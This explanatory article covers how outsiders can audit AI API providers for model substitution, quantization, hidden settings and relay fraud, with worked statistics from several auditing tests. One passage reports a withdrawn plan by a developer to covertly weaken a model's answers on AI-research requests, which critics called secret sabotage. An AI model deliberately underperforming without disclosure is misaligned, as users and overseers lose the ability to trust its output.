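# Checking from outside whether an AI service does what its provider claims

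## What providers claim and what an outsider can observe

Most people and organisations that use a large AI model send text over the internet to a company that runs it, the provider, which sends text back. Providers make claims about which model answers, what happens to the customer's data and how much text the customer has to pay for. Customers cannot inspect the data centre, so anyone who wants to test these claims has to do so from outside. A black-box check is a test that uses only what an ordinary customer can send, receive and observe. Such checks slightly predate the chatbot boom. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found significant shifts in a third of the machine-learning services they tested.

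The reply to a request gives a customer little evidence for checking a provider's claims. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, gives an example in its November 2026 version in which a program asks the model gpt-6.2-astra to say hello in one sentence. The program sends the request to an endpoint, an address where a provider offers one named model to programs. The reply contains a greeting, the name of the model, the reason the text stopped, a service tier and an empty field for log probabilities (discussed below). It also lists the number of tokens (words or parts of words) used to calculate the bill, 19 in and 10 out. The equivalent page from a competitor, Anthropic's *Create a Message*, shows a similar record that also includes the region and speed of processing.

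The reply contains nothing about the hardware, the model's number format, any system prompt (instructions the provider places before the user's text) or what the provider keeps afterwards. The model's name is only a text field that the server fills in. OpenAI's example has a timestamp from March 2025, before even GPT-5 came out, so somebody evidently typed a newer model's name into an older record. OpenAI also used to return a "system fingerprint" that changed when the backend configuration changed, but it now marks that field as deprecated.

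### The claims

Outsiders can test, with varying success, providers' claims about model identity, precision, constancy over time, token counts, data handling and the marking of outputs.

A model's identity matters to anyone who chose it for its reputation or test scores, and to scientists who publish results under its name. Large models cost more to run than small ones, so a provider can save money by charging for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and answering with the 70-billion version. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, call this model substitution. They add that a provider may also send requests to a less busy variant when one model is overloaded.

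Precision is the number format in which the provider stores the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Storing each weight in fewer bits, called quantization, saves memory and usually time. For example, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only 35 at 4 bits. Customers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, often choose among many providers of the same model, and precision is part of that choice. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to such providers. Its documentation page, *Provider Routing*, lists eleven number formats by which a customer can filter, plus the value "unknown".

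Many providers also offer endpoints pinned to one version of a model, which implies that the model won't change. Developers rely on this to keep their products from breaking. Researchers need it to repeat an experiment, and a regulator that assessed a model in January assumes that the same model is answering in June. Providers still have ordinary reasons to make changes, such as adopting faster software or fixing a newly found way around the safety training. Some changes happen without the provider's approval. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok on the platform X got a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

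Providers charge by the token. A customer can count the tokens in the visible text, but reasoning models also produce text that the customer pays for and may never see. For that text, the customer has only the provider's count, and the provider earns more by overstating it.

Customers rely on the provider's promise not to keep their prompts, train on them or move them out of a region. Hospitals, law firms and software companies have the most to lose. A provider or middleman could use stored prompts as training material. OpenRouter labels providers that may log prompts but warns that the label is "not a definitive source". Unless the customer changes the setting, it will use providers that store data and may train on it.

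The last claim is that outputs carry a watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect. The people who rely on this claim are mostly platforms, teachers and newsrooms trying to identify synthetic material, rather than customers. A provider that secretly omitted the watermark would save some engineering work and might please customers who don't want their text recognised as synthetic.

### Relays

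Customers often reach a provider through a relay, a third party that resells or forwards access to models that other companies run. OpenRouter, which is openly documented, tells customers which providers serve a model and lets them choose. Other relays disclose much less. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "shadow API" for a relay that sells access to proprietary models using its own credentials, gets around the developer's regional blocks and does not document where the answers come from.

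Developers use relays because of price, payment and geography. OpenAI does not serve China, Russia or Iran directly, and Anthropic forbids sales in unsupported regions. According to Qian, in *How to Use Banned US Models in China*, the Chinese government has explicitly banned only ChatGPT, but the national firewall also blocks Claude and Gemini. A relay gets around all these obstacles. The developer changes one address in a program's settings and pays by WeChat or Alipay, and the relay forwards each request as if it came from the relay's own location.

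Relay access is also cheap, which should make a customer suspicious. Qian (2026), in a later investigation of what Chinese developers call transfer stations, found access to Anthropic's models at as little as 10% of the official price. Part of the discount comes from using free trial credits claimed in bulk, leftover quota, and flat-rate subscriptions split among several users. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, adds stolen credit cards and unprotected customer-support bots. Relays can also earn money by answering with a cheaper model, inflating token counts, and keeping the logs. Chinese developers say that some relays sell those logs, though Qian could not verify it. Inflated token counts are hard to prove from a customer's bill, because a relay that keeps switching accounts also raises the bill by losing the discount for repeated text.

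Many researchers use shadow APIs. In papers from two 2024 conferences, Zhang and colleagues found 92 projects whose code called a language model over the internet, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. They traced the addresses of these APIs through the code-sharing site GitHub to 17 services and 187 papers. They tested three of the services and found signs of substitution at some endpoints. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services. A customer who uses a relay has to trust a second party, which can violate any of the six claims even if the model's developer upholds them all.

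### Why the same request gives different answers

An honest provider's endpoint and a trusted copy of the same model can answer the same request differently because of how models produce text. An outsider therefore can't check the provider's claim just by seeing whether the two answers match.

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For token *i* with logit *z*ᵢ, at temperature *T*, the probability is

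P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

and the software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose only three tokens are in play, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 they are 87%, 12% and 2%, so a lower temperature makes the favourite likelier. At zero the formula breaks down, and by convention the software simply takes the token with the highest logit, which engineers call greedy decoding. A log probability, or logprob, is the logarithm of the probability at temperature 1.

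Greedy decoding should give the same text every time, but mostly it does not. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In practice, the order varies because a server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. The same request therefore gets very slightly different logits at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then diverges because every later token depends on the earlier ones.

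Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab argued in September 2025 that varying load is the primary reason nearly all endpoints are nondeterministic, whatever kind of chip they use (quoted in Willison, 2025). Their test produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs at temperature zero, a figure that Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) repeats. Software can fix this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one implementation. The fix slows inference somewhat, and a customer cannot make a provider use it.

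Different chips and software add variation. When Cai and colleagues ran two small open models on their own machines and compared the greedy outputs with those of commercial services on 100 prompts, none matched exactly. Customers of newer models often cannot set the temperature to zero. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that the model ignores the setting, and a user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, shows the same restriction for most of OpenAI's reasoning models.

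### Levels of access

How far an auditor can get depends on what there is to work with.

| Access | What the auditor has | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Answers, plus the provider's own figures for model name and tokens | Each answer carries little information |
| Text with logprobs | Log probabilities for the likeliest tokens at each position | The provider decides whether to return them |
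| Network traffic from one's own device | Addresses contacted, amount and timing of data, sometimes its content | The view ends at the first server |
| Local copy of open weights | The model itself, at a known precision | Needs suitable hardware; impossible for proprietary models |
| Official endpoint | Answers from the model's own developer | The developer's service is a black box too |

A local copy or an official endpoint serves as the reference, the trusted source with which the auditor compares a suspect endpoint. For proprietary models only the official endpoint is available. It can help to expose a dishonest relay, but it offers no independent standard for judging the developer. (Attestation, a signed statement by the hardware about which software and weights it is running, would provide firmer evidence, but the provider has to set it up.)

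Logprobs are informative because a single output token can come with values for up to 20 candidates, but few endpoints return them. Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt to all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter at the time of their 2025 test. Of the 710 that answered properly, 164 (23%) returned logprobs on request. That share may have changed since. Anthropic's current parameter list has no logprobs option. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, OpenAI customers quote an error message stating that logprobs are unavailable for reasoning models, although one user still got some from GPT-5.1. Providers have a defensible reason to restrict logprobs, since researchers have used detailed probability data to work out proprietary facts about a model's internal structure.

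Even logprobs vary from one request to the next, so with any of these kinds of access, the auditor needs statistics to compare two noisy sets of measurements.

### A test with numbers

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the data may contradict. Here, the null hypothesis is that the provider is honest. Cai and colleagues define this to mean that, for every prompt, the endpoint produces each possible answer with the same probability as the model the provider claims to serve.

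In a hypothetical test, an auditor asks for a coin flip in one word, knowing from long use of the reference that the claimed model answers "heads" 70% of the time. The auditor sends the prompt 20 times, having decided beforehand to flag the endpoint if "heads" comes up 10 times or fewer. Under the binomial distribution, an endpoint that serves the claimed model has a 4.8% chance of being flagged, which is the test's false-alarm rate. The test's power is the chance of flagging an endpoint that does depart from the claim, and it depends heavily on the size of the departure and the number of requests.

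| What the endpoint serves | Share of "heads" | Flagged after 20 requests (10 or fewer) | Flagged after 200 requests (128 or fewer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimed model | 70% | 4.8% | about 4% |
| A different model | 40% | 87% | over 99% |
| The claimed model, slightly altered | 60% | 24% | about 89% |
| The different model for one request in five | 64% | 14% | about 53% |

Twenty requests usually detect crude substitution, but they fail to detect partial substitution (the last row) six times out of seven. Sending more requests improves detection but costs more money.

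Auditors often report a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one they got if the null hypothesis is true. Eight "heads" out of 20 would give a p-value of about 0.005. Running the 20-request test every hour on an endpoint that works as claimed would raise a false alarm about once a day, so continuous monitoring needs a much stricter threshold than a single check.

All these figures depend on the 70% rate for "heads". Suppose a provider runs exactly the right model, but on different chips or with different software, and "heads" comes up 66% of the time. The test then wrongly flags that provider more often as the number of requests grows, in about 10% of cases with 20 requests and about 30% with 200.

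## What counts as serving the same model

Flagging a provider for using different chips is a false alarm only if the provider's promise allowed them. "The same model" has at least four meanings, and an endpoint can satisfy some but not others.

### Four meanings

In the most literal sense, a provider serves the same model if it loads exactly the same weights, the numbers that the developer trained. This definition rules out some harmless changes. If an engineer reorders the neurons inside a layer and moves their connections with them, the list of weights changes but the model still performs the same calculation. Identical weights also don't guarantee that two services will perform equally well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products with the same weights, Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for everyone else. Fable has extra safeguards, which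 hand cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In tests of cybersecurity skills such as exploit development, Mythos scores far higher than Opus 4.8, while Fable scores about the same as Opus 4.8.

Two endpoints can also count as the same if they have the same output distribution, as the null hypothesis in the coin-flip test assumes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put this assumption into symbols. They write P(y | x) for the probability that the reference gives answer y to prompt x, Q(y | x) for the endpoint's probability, and π(x) for the share of prompt x among the user's requests. The endpoint passes if, for every x and y,

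π(x) P(y | x) = π(x) Q(y | x)

This equation does not include the weights, so a provider could satisfy it with a different model, or violate it by running the right model at the wrong temperature. Prompts the user never sends have π(x) = 0, so for them the two sides are equal whatever the endpoint would have answered.

Many customers care only whether the model works equally well for their purpose. A company that uses a model to write code wants the code to work and may not mind how it looks. Gao and colleagues' method can test for this too, because the auditor chooses which feature of the answers to compare. If the auditor compares whether answers pass an automatic check, two endpoints count as equal when they pass equally often, even if they never produce the same text. The Chinese developer Moonshot does something similar with its Kimi Vendor Verifier, which scores other hosts of its models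 on set tasks. Equal output distributions guarantee equal performance, but identical weights do not. In 2025, for example, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse although nobody had replaced the model.

Finally, "the same model" can mean whatever the contract or documentation says. If a provider reserves the right to update a model or send some requests elsewhere, it can change the weights without violating its terms. A provider that promised not to add a system prompt would violate its terms by adding one, even if the weights stayed the same.

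### From a difference to a broken promise

Customers who suspect a provider often reason as follows:

1. The provider promised to serve model M.
2. The endpoint's outputs differ from M's outputs.
3. Therefore the provider broke its promise.

The argument also depends on a false premise, that every honest way of serving M produces the outputs the auditor got from the reference. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists the choices that honest hosts make, usually without documenting them: the temperature, cutoffs that exclude unlikely tokens, penalties for repetition, a default system prompt and the software that runs the model. It also treats some reductions in precision as legitimate.

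Such settings can have large effects. In the earlier example, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9% at temperature 1. A common cutoff, top-p, keeps tokens in order from most to least likely until their combined probability reaches a chosen total, and drops the rest. At a total of 90%, the third token is dropped, and the other two rise to 73% and 27%. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of any token that has already appeared in the answer. If the first token has already appeared and the penalty is 1.5, its probability falls from 67% to 31%, and the second token becomes the most likely at 51%.

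Mei and colleagues found a penalty of about that size at an endpoint run by a model's own developer. An auditor who ran the published weights without the penalty would therefore find that the developer's service differed from the developer's model.

Even a large difference in outputs does not prove that a host swapped the model. Gao and colleagues found that some hosts' versions of Llama produced outputs further from those of Meta's released weights than a different model's would have been. If those hosts were running Llama, their settings or software errors distorted the outputs more than substituting another model would have.

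### The composite null

Auditors can deal with this by testing a composite null, which is a null hypothesis that covers every legitimate way of serving the claimed model. Mei and colleagues call the set of legitimate configurations C, and their null hypothesis is that at least one configuration in C produced the answers the auditor received. The auditor runs M under each configuration, works out how extreme the result can get by chance, and flags the endpoint only if its result is too extreme for all of them.

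This lowers the test's power. Suppose honest settings in the coin-flip test can put the share of "heads" anywhere between 60% and 75%. With 200 requests, the auditor has to lower the threshold from 128 "heads" to 108 to keep the false-alarm rate within 5% for every honest provider.

| What the endpoint serves | Share of "heads" | Flagged with a single reference (128 or fewer) | Flagged with the composite null (108 or fewer) |
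|---|---|---|---|
| The claimed model, reference settings | 70% | about 4% | under 0.1% |
| The claimed model, other honest settings | 60% | about 89% | about 5% |
| A different model for every request | 40% | over 99% | over 99% |
| A different model for one request in five | 64% | about 53% | about 0.2% |

Under the wider definition, the test passes the honest provider at 60% and still catches a complete swap, but it almost always misses partial substitution. Sending more requests would not help, because an honest provider could also produce 64%. The auditor needs other prompts, or a feature of the answers that changes with substitution but not with the settings an honest provider might use.

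Mei and colleagues recalibrated two older tests, one of them Gao and colleagues', to allow for the same legitimate configurations as their own test. With 200 requests, both older tests had zero power to detect a provider that sends a tenth of its requests to a different model. Mei and colleagues were evaluating rivals to their own test, and they adapted the older tests to answers of at most 30 tokens, but a check closer to Gao and colleagues' original design also had zero power. A null hypothesis that allows for too few legitimate configurations can cause false alarms. When Mei and colleagues removed the penalties from the legitimate set, their own test flagged the developer's endpoint for the model Qwen3.8-27B in 27% of audits.

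Statistics cannot settle what belongs in C, so somebody has to decide. Mei and colleagues include 4-bit weights, which suits an auditor who is looking for a different model, but a customer who paid for 16-bit weights would want them excluded. For Gao and colleagues, the problem is distortion that the provider does not disclose. One could therefore count a setting as legitimate if the provider has documented it, but the auditor would then need a separate null for each provider. A general-purpose null can be unfair to a provider that discloses its settings. Mei and colleagues' test flagged one endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones, even though the endpoint is documented as adding its own system prompt.

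### Replacements that companies announced, and some they hid

Anthropic documents in detail when another model answers in place of Fable 5. Automatic classifiers check each request for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In the apps, a flagged request goes to an Opus model, which at launch was Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice naming it. Customers who send requests from their own programs get a refusal unless they have asked for a fallback. If they have, the reply's model field names the model that answered, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those replies lack the usual marker of a switch, so the program has to check the model field to identify which model answered.

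Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists Opus 5 as the current replacement for biology and AI development, and Opus 4.8 for cyberattack techniques. The classifiers also check files and search results, so a user can trigger a switch without typing anything sensitive.

An auditor who sent security questions to the app and looked only at the text of the answers could correctly detect a different model, but would be wrong to conclude that the provider had broken its promise. Evaluators also have to track the switch. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports a top score for Fable 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8, so the score covers two models under one name. The British government's AI Security Institute has testing software that records which model produced each answer, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

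Anthropic at first treated some requests about developing frontier language models differently. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, under which these requests would bring neither a fallback nor a notice. Anthropic would instead make the answers less effective by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or fine-tuning a small set of weights. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

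Researchers objected within hours of the release in June 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball called the measure "secret sabotage" and that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called Anthropic "anti-science". Anthropic backed down in about a day. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes its explanation that people can probe visible safeguards, so these take time to make robust, whereas it could target hidden ones more narrowly and ship them sooner. Anthropic conceded that this was "the wrong tradeoff" and made the fallback visible.

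Anthropic had disclosed the original policy in a paragraph of a 319-page document, but customers had no way to tell whether a particular answer had been weakened. Altering the prompt or steering the model would have left the weights unchanged, so the name "Fable 5" would have been literally accurate. Outside testing would have been little use, because 200 requests drawn at random from all traffic would have had a 94% chance of including no affected request.

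DeepSeek (2026) announced a much broader replacement in September. From the 14th, all requests for its V4 Pro model would go to the new V4.1 Flash, at Flash prices, until V4.1 Pro came out. The company argued that Flash performed better, cost less and ran faster. According to its *Change Log* (2026), it then withdrew the plan and kept V4 Pro running "in response to user demand".

DeepSeek's own scores suggest why some users might have objected to the replacement, which would have been a downgrade for them but an improvement for others. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, Flash scored 90.6 and Pro 87.9. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Flash scored 36.8 and Pro 42.7, both without tools.

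DeepSeek redirected the name of the older V4 Flash to V4.1 Flash. In October it upgraded the model behind the name deepseek-flash, whose score on the exam rose to 42.6. DeepSeek presents that name as a way to reach the latest version, so it kept its promise, but the upgrade could still have ruined an experiment in progress. CloudBase (2026), a cloud platform, gave users of an older DeepSeek model until 27 September to change the name in their code. After that it would switch them automatically and charge the newer model's price, so a developer who missed the notice would pay for a model their code didn't name.

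A service that uses a router may not promise any particular model M. The Chinese-language outlet 商傳媒, in *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), reported secondhand that a router in the coding tool Cursor picked a model for each query by context, complexity and subject, and that early testers saved 30% to 50%. Customers of such a service have bought a selection procedure, so it makes little sense to compare its outputs with any single model's. They can still test whether the answers are good enough for the price.

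Precision is harder to judge because the documentation often doesn't specify it. Mei and colleagues studied 26 ordinary endpoints for two open-weight models. The listed precision was an 8-bit format called FP8 for 14 of them and a 16-bit format for four. The other eight, including one run by Qwen's own developer, had no listed precision. Suppose that another of those eight uses FP8. Its weights are then rounded versions of a 16-bit original and its outputs shift a little, perhaps with no loss that a customer would notice. The customer could argue that a model's bare name means the weights as published. The host could reply that when a precision is listed, it is usually FP8. Without an agreed default, a test that detected FP8 would not show that the host had broken a promise.

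### A perfect imitation

Suppose a provider claims to serve model M but secretly serves N, a cheaper model with different weights and training history. For every prompt anyone ever sends, N gives each possible answer with the same probability as M would. Is the provider's claim false?

The provider's claim to serve M is false if it refers to weights but true if it refers to outputs, since Gao and colleagues' equation does not cover prompts that nobody sends. However many requests an auditor made, no test based on the answers could flag N more often than M itself, although N's speed might reveal the substitution. Real substitutes are rarely this good, but some partial ones already escape detection. Mei and colleagues' test flagged a mixture at most 7% of the time when up to a quarter of the longer answers came from the previous release of Qwen, served from its developer's platform.

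A copy of M with its neurons reordered is M for all practical purposes, because it matches M on every possible prompt. The same argument is weaker for N, which matches M only on the prompts that people happen to send, and nobody has a list of those in advance.

A customer who wants only the text gets the same quality, but the provider has charged for a model that costs more to run and kept the saving. If the provider is a relay, M's developer has lost a sale. A scientist could keep the data but would be wrong to explain them by how M was built. A regulator that approved M has a more serious problem, because all its evidence about training, internal safeguards and rare dangerous requests concerns a model that is not running. By assumption, N always behaves as M does, but the regulator could not have known that when it let the service operate.

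## Comparing an endpoint's outputs with a reference model

Few real substitutes imitate the claimed model perfectly. An auditor who has a trusted copy of that model can therefore send the same prompts to the copy and the endpoint, and test whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. The coin-flip test did this with a one-word answer. Longer answers are harder to compare. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the number of possible 50-token answers has more than 250 digits, and even an endpoint running the claimed model may never repeat an answer the reference gave. The auditor has to reduce the answers to something simpler before comparing them.

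### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues reduce each pair of answers to the number of positions at which both have the same token. They call this measure of similarity the Hamming kernel. For answers y and y′ it is

k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

where the term for position i is 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't. The test then checks whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do. It uses a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

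MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are separate answers from the reference, q and q′ are separate answers from the endpoint, and E is the average over all their possible answers. If the reference and the endpoint have the same output distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

Suppose the reference answers a prompt with "the red car" and "the red bus", the endpoint answers with "a red car" and "a red van", and each word is a token. The two reference answers match at two positions, and so do the two endpoint answers. When each reference answer is compared with each endpoint answer, "the red car" and "a red car" match at two positions and the other three pairs match only at "red", so the average is 1.25. The estimated MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.25 = 1.5.

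The auditor can shuffle the labels to test whether 1.5 is more than chance would produce. If the endpoint is honest, it doesn't matter which answers are labelled "reference" and which "endpoint". The auditor pools the four answers, splits them into two new pairs and recalculates the estimate. Of the three possible splits, the original gives 1.5 and the others give 0 and −1.5 (an estimate can be negative, although the true MMD cannot). The p-value is the share of splits whose estimate is at least as large as the original one, here one in three. With so few answers it could not be lower, even if the endpoint's answers had no words in common with the reference's. Four answers from each source would allow 35 splits and a p-value as low as 3%. A real audit uses hundreds of answers and a random selection of shuffles. It compares only answers to the same prompt and averages the results over prompts.

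Gao and colleagues tried the test on five open models that they had altered themselves, by storing the weights in fewer bits or adding a watermark. They asked each model to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia, in five languages, for up to 50 tokens. With 10 answers per prompt from each side, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It did poorly on one alteration, storing the weights in the 16-bit format fp16 instead of at 32 bits. There its power started much lower and rose only slowly as they collected more answers. (For these trials they worked out p-values by sampling repeatedly from the reference. Shuffling gave similar results.)

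The Hamming kernel misses some differences because it treats each position separately. Suppose the reference answers "red car" or "blue bus" with equal probability, and the endpoint answers "red bus" or "blue car", also with equal probability. They never give the same answer, yet the MMD is exactly zero because each word is equally common at its position in both. A kernel that counted only identical answers would detect this difference, but it is nearly useless for long answers because hardly any are identical. On the Wikipedia prompts, its power was about 5%, no better than chance.

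The test detected every swap between models from different families. Swaps within the Llama family were harder to detect. When the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 replaced the 70-billion version, the kind of swap that would save a provider the most money, the test detected it only 53% of the time. The test is also weak on very small changes. Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small models, many with only tiny changes, and found that the test gave an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

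In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints where nine companies served four Llama models. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as legitimate, so they flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both versions. They flagged 11 of the 31, eight of them at Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity, and no audit cost more than a dollar. These results are too old to show what the same companies serve today. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, had co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this in the paper and state that no audited company saw the results before publication.

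Some of the flagged endpoints worked well. The test flagged both Fireworks' and Perplexity's endpoints for Llama 3.1 8B. On a set of programming problems, the reference copy of the model had an average accuracy of 67%, while Fireworks' endpoint scored 68% and Perplexity's scored 6%.

### The rank-based uniformity test

Sending each prompt ten times uses up the auditor's budget on a few prompts, and a provider could notice the repetition. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) proposed sending each prompt to the endpoint only once and repeating it on a local copy of the model, usually 100 times. They presented their paper, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

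If the endpoint runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is simply a 101st draw from the distribution that produced the 100 local answers. The auditor gives every answer a numerical score and puts all 101 in order. The endpoint's answer is then equally likely to be in any place, just as a runner picked at random from a race is as likely to have come third as ninetieth. In symbols, the answer's rank is

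r = (a + U × b) / 100

where a is the number of local answers with a lower score, b is the number with the same score, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 80 local answers score lower and 10 score the same, r falls somewhere between 0.80 and 0.90. Over many prompts, an honest endpoint's ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1, a pattern that statisticians call a uniform distribution. This holds for any score, but the test has power only if the score tends to differ between models.

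Zhu and colleagues compared five scores and chose the average log-rank because it best separated models from their altered versions. At each position in an answer, the auditor uses the local copy to rank every token in the vocabulary from most to least likely, then notes the rank of the token that appears in the answer. The score is the average of the natural logarithms of these ranks. A three-token answer with ranks of 1, 1 and 8 scores (0 + 0 + 2.08) / 3, or about 0.69, while an answer made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0. A different model will often produce tokens further down the claimed model's list, so its answers tend to score higher.

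A Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the ranks are from an even spread. With n ranks in ascending order, r₍₁₎ to r₍ₙ₎, its statistic is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Four evenly spread ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are close to these values and give a statistic of about 0.02. Ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.61. If the endpoint were serving the reference model, the statistic would exceed roughly 0.45 only 5% of the time, so the auditor would flag the second result.

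Each prompt needs only one request, so 100 requests can cover 100 different prompts. Zhu and colleagues took their prompts from real conversations between users and ChatGPT, which makes the audit look like ordinary traffic. The auditor has to generate 10,000 answers on its own hardware and calculate the score of each. This requires the reference model's weights, so the test works only for open-weight models.

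Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent anything from none to all of their requests to an altered model, and averaged each test's power over that range. A test no better than chance would average about 0.05.

| Alteration | Rank test | Gao and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights (three models) | 0.39 to 0.64 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| 8-bit weights (three models) | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
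| Hidden prompt that disables safety training (two models, three prompts) | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

The rank test was also better at detecting the complete replacement of one model with another, among five models, and at detecting fine-tuning, which it did within the first pass through 500 training examples. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit weights. In a further trial with programming questions, Gao and colleagues' test did slightly better on the 4-bit version of Google's Gemma, scoring 0.17 against the rank test's 0.14.

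The comparison put Gao and colleagues' older test at some disadvantage. To keep the number of requests equal, Zhu and colleagues gave it 10 prompts with 10 answers each, whereas its designers had used 25 prompts and found that more prompts improve its power. But an audit of real services exposed a weakness in the test's Hamming kernel. The test flagged Hugging Face's endpoint for Mistral 7B in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in 19%. The endpoint was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position, so hardly anything matched. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the older test's rate fell to 21%.

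In the main trials, the reference and the endpoint always used the same settings, including temperature. Zhu and colleagues also showed that their test readily detects a change of temperature. They regard this as an advantage, since a customer who asks for one temperature should not get another. This sensitivity is a drawback, however, for an auditor who doesn't know what settings an honest host would use.

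### API-TAIL

Mei and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies designed *API-TAIL* for auditors in that position and published it in October 2026. They observed that a host's settings affect all its answers in a similar way. A provider that secretly sends a tenth of its requests to another model adds some odd-looking answers and leaves the rest unchanged. The test therefore tries to cancel out any shift that affects the whole batch, then counts the odd answers that remain.

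The auditor first runs each answer through a local copy of the claimed model to see how surprising it is. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. For each position t and each possible temperature T, the copy's probabilities also give the average surprisal to expect, Hₜ(T), and its variance, σₜ²(T). If sₜ(T) is the surprisal of the token that actually appeared, the score of the whole answer is

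z(T) = Σₜ (sₜ(T) − Hₜ(T)) / √(Σₜ σₜ²(T))

The score z is the number of standard deviations by which an answer is more surprising than a typical answer from the claimed model. Suppose an answer has four tokens, and each is one of three candidates to which the model gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The expected surprisal is 0.83 per token, with a variance of 0.42. An answer that contains the most likely token three times and the second most likely once has a z of about −0.5, which is unremarkable. An answer made up only of 9% tokens has a z of about 4.8.

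Next, the auditor looks for the temperature that makes the batch look typical. If a host runs the model at 0.7 and the auditor scores its answers at 1, the answers will seem too predictable, and most z scores will be negative. API-TAIL tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the z scores closest to zero. This fitted temperature may differ from the one the host used, because it also absorbs much of the effect of penalties, cutoffs and default system prompts. Substitution shifts it only a little. On short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, replacing a tenth of the batch moved the average fitted temperature from 0.50 to 0.57.

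The auditor then counts the answers whose z is still above 3. If the scores were exactly normally distributed, 200 honest answers would include about 0.3 of these on average. Real text and settings produce more, so Mei and colleagues set the threshold for this count by experiment. They ran the claimed model under each of 16 to 19 legitimate setups, simulated 2,000 honest audits per setup, and found the count that only 5% of those audits exceeded. They used the highest of these counts as the threshold for all setups. It was between 5 and 8 answers in 200, depending on the model and answer length.

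They checked the false-alarm rate on the 26 ordinary endpoints (17 for Qwen3.8-27B and 9 for Gemma-4-31B-it), which they presumed to be honest. They used short answers of at most 30 tokens at temperature 0.5 and longer answers of up to 400 tokens at each host's default settings. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. To measure power, they mixed answers from other models into answers that the claimed model had produced locally. The table gives the power with 200 requests when another model supplied a tenth of the answers.

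| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, third-party host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
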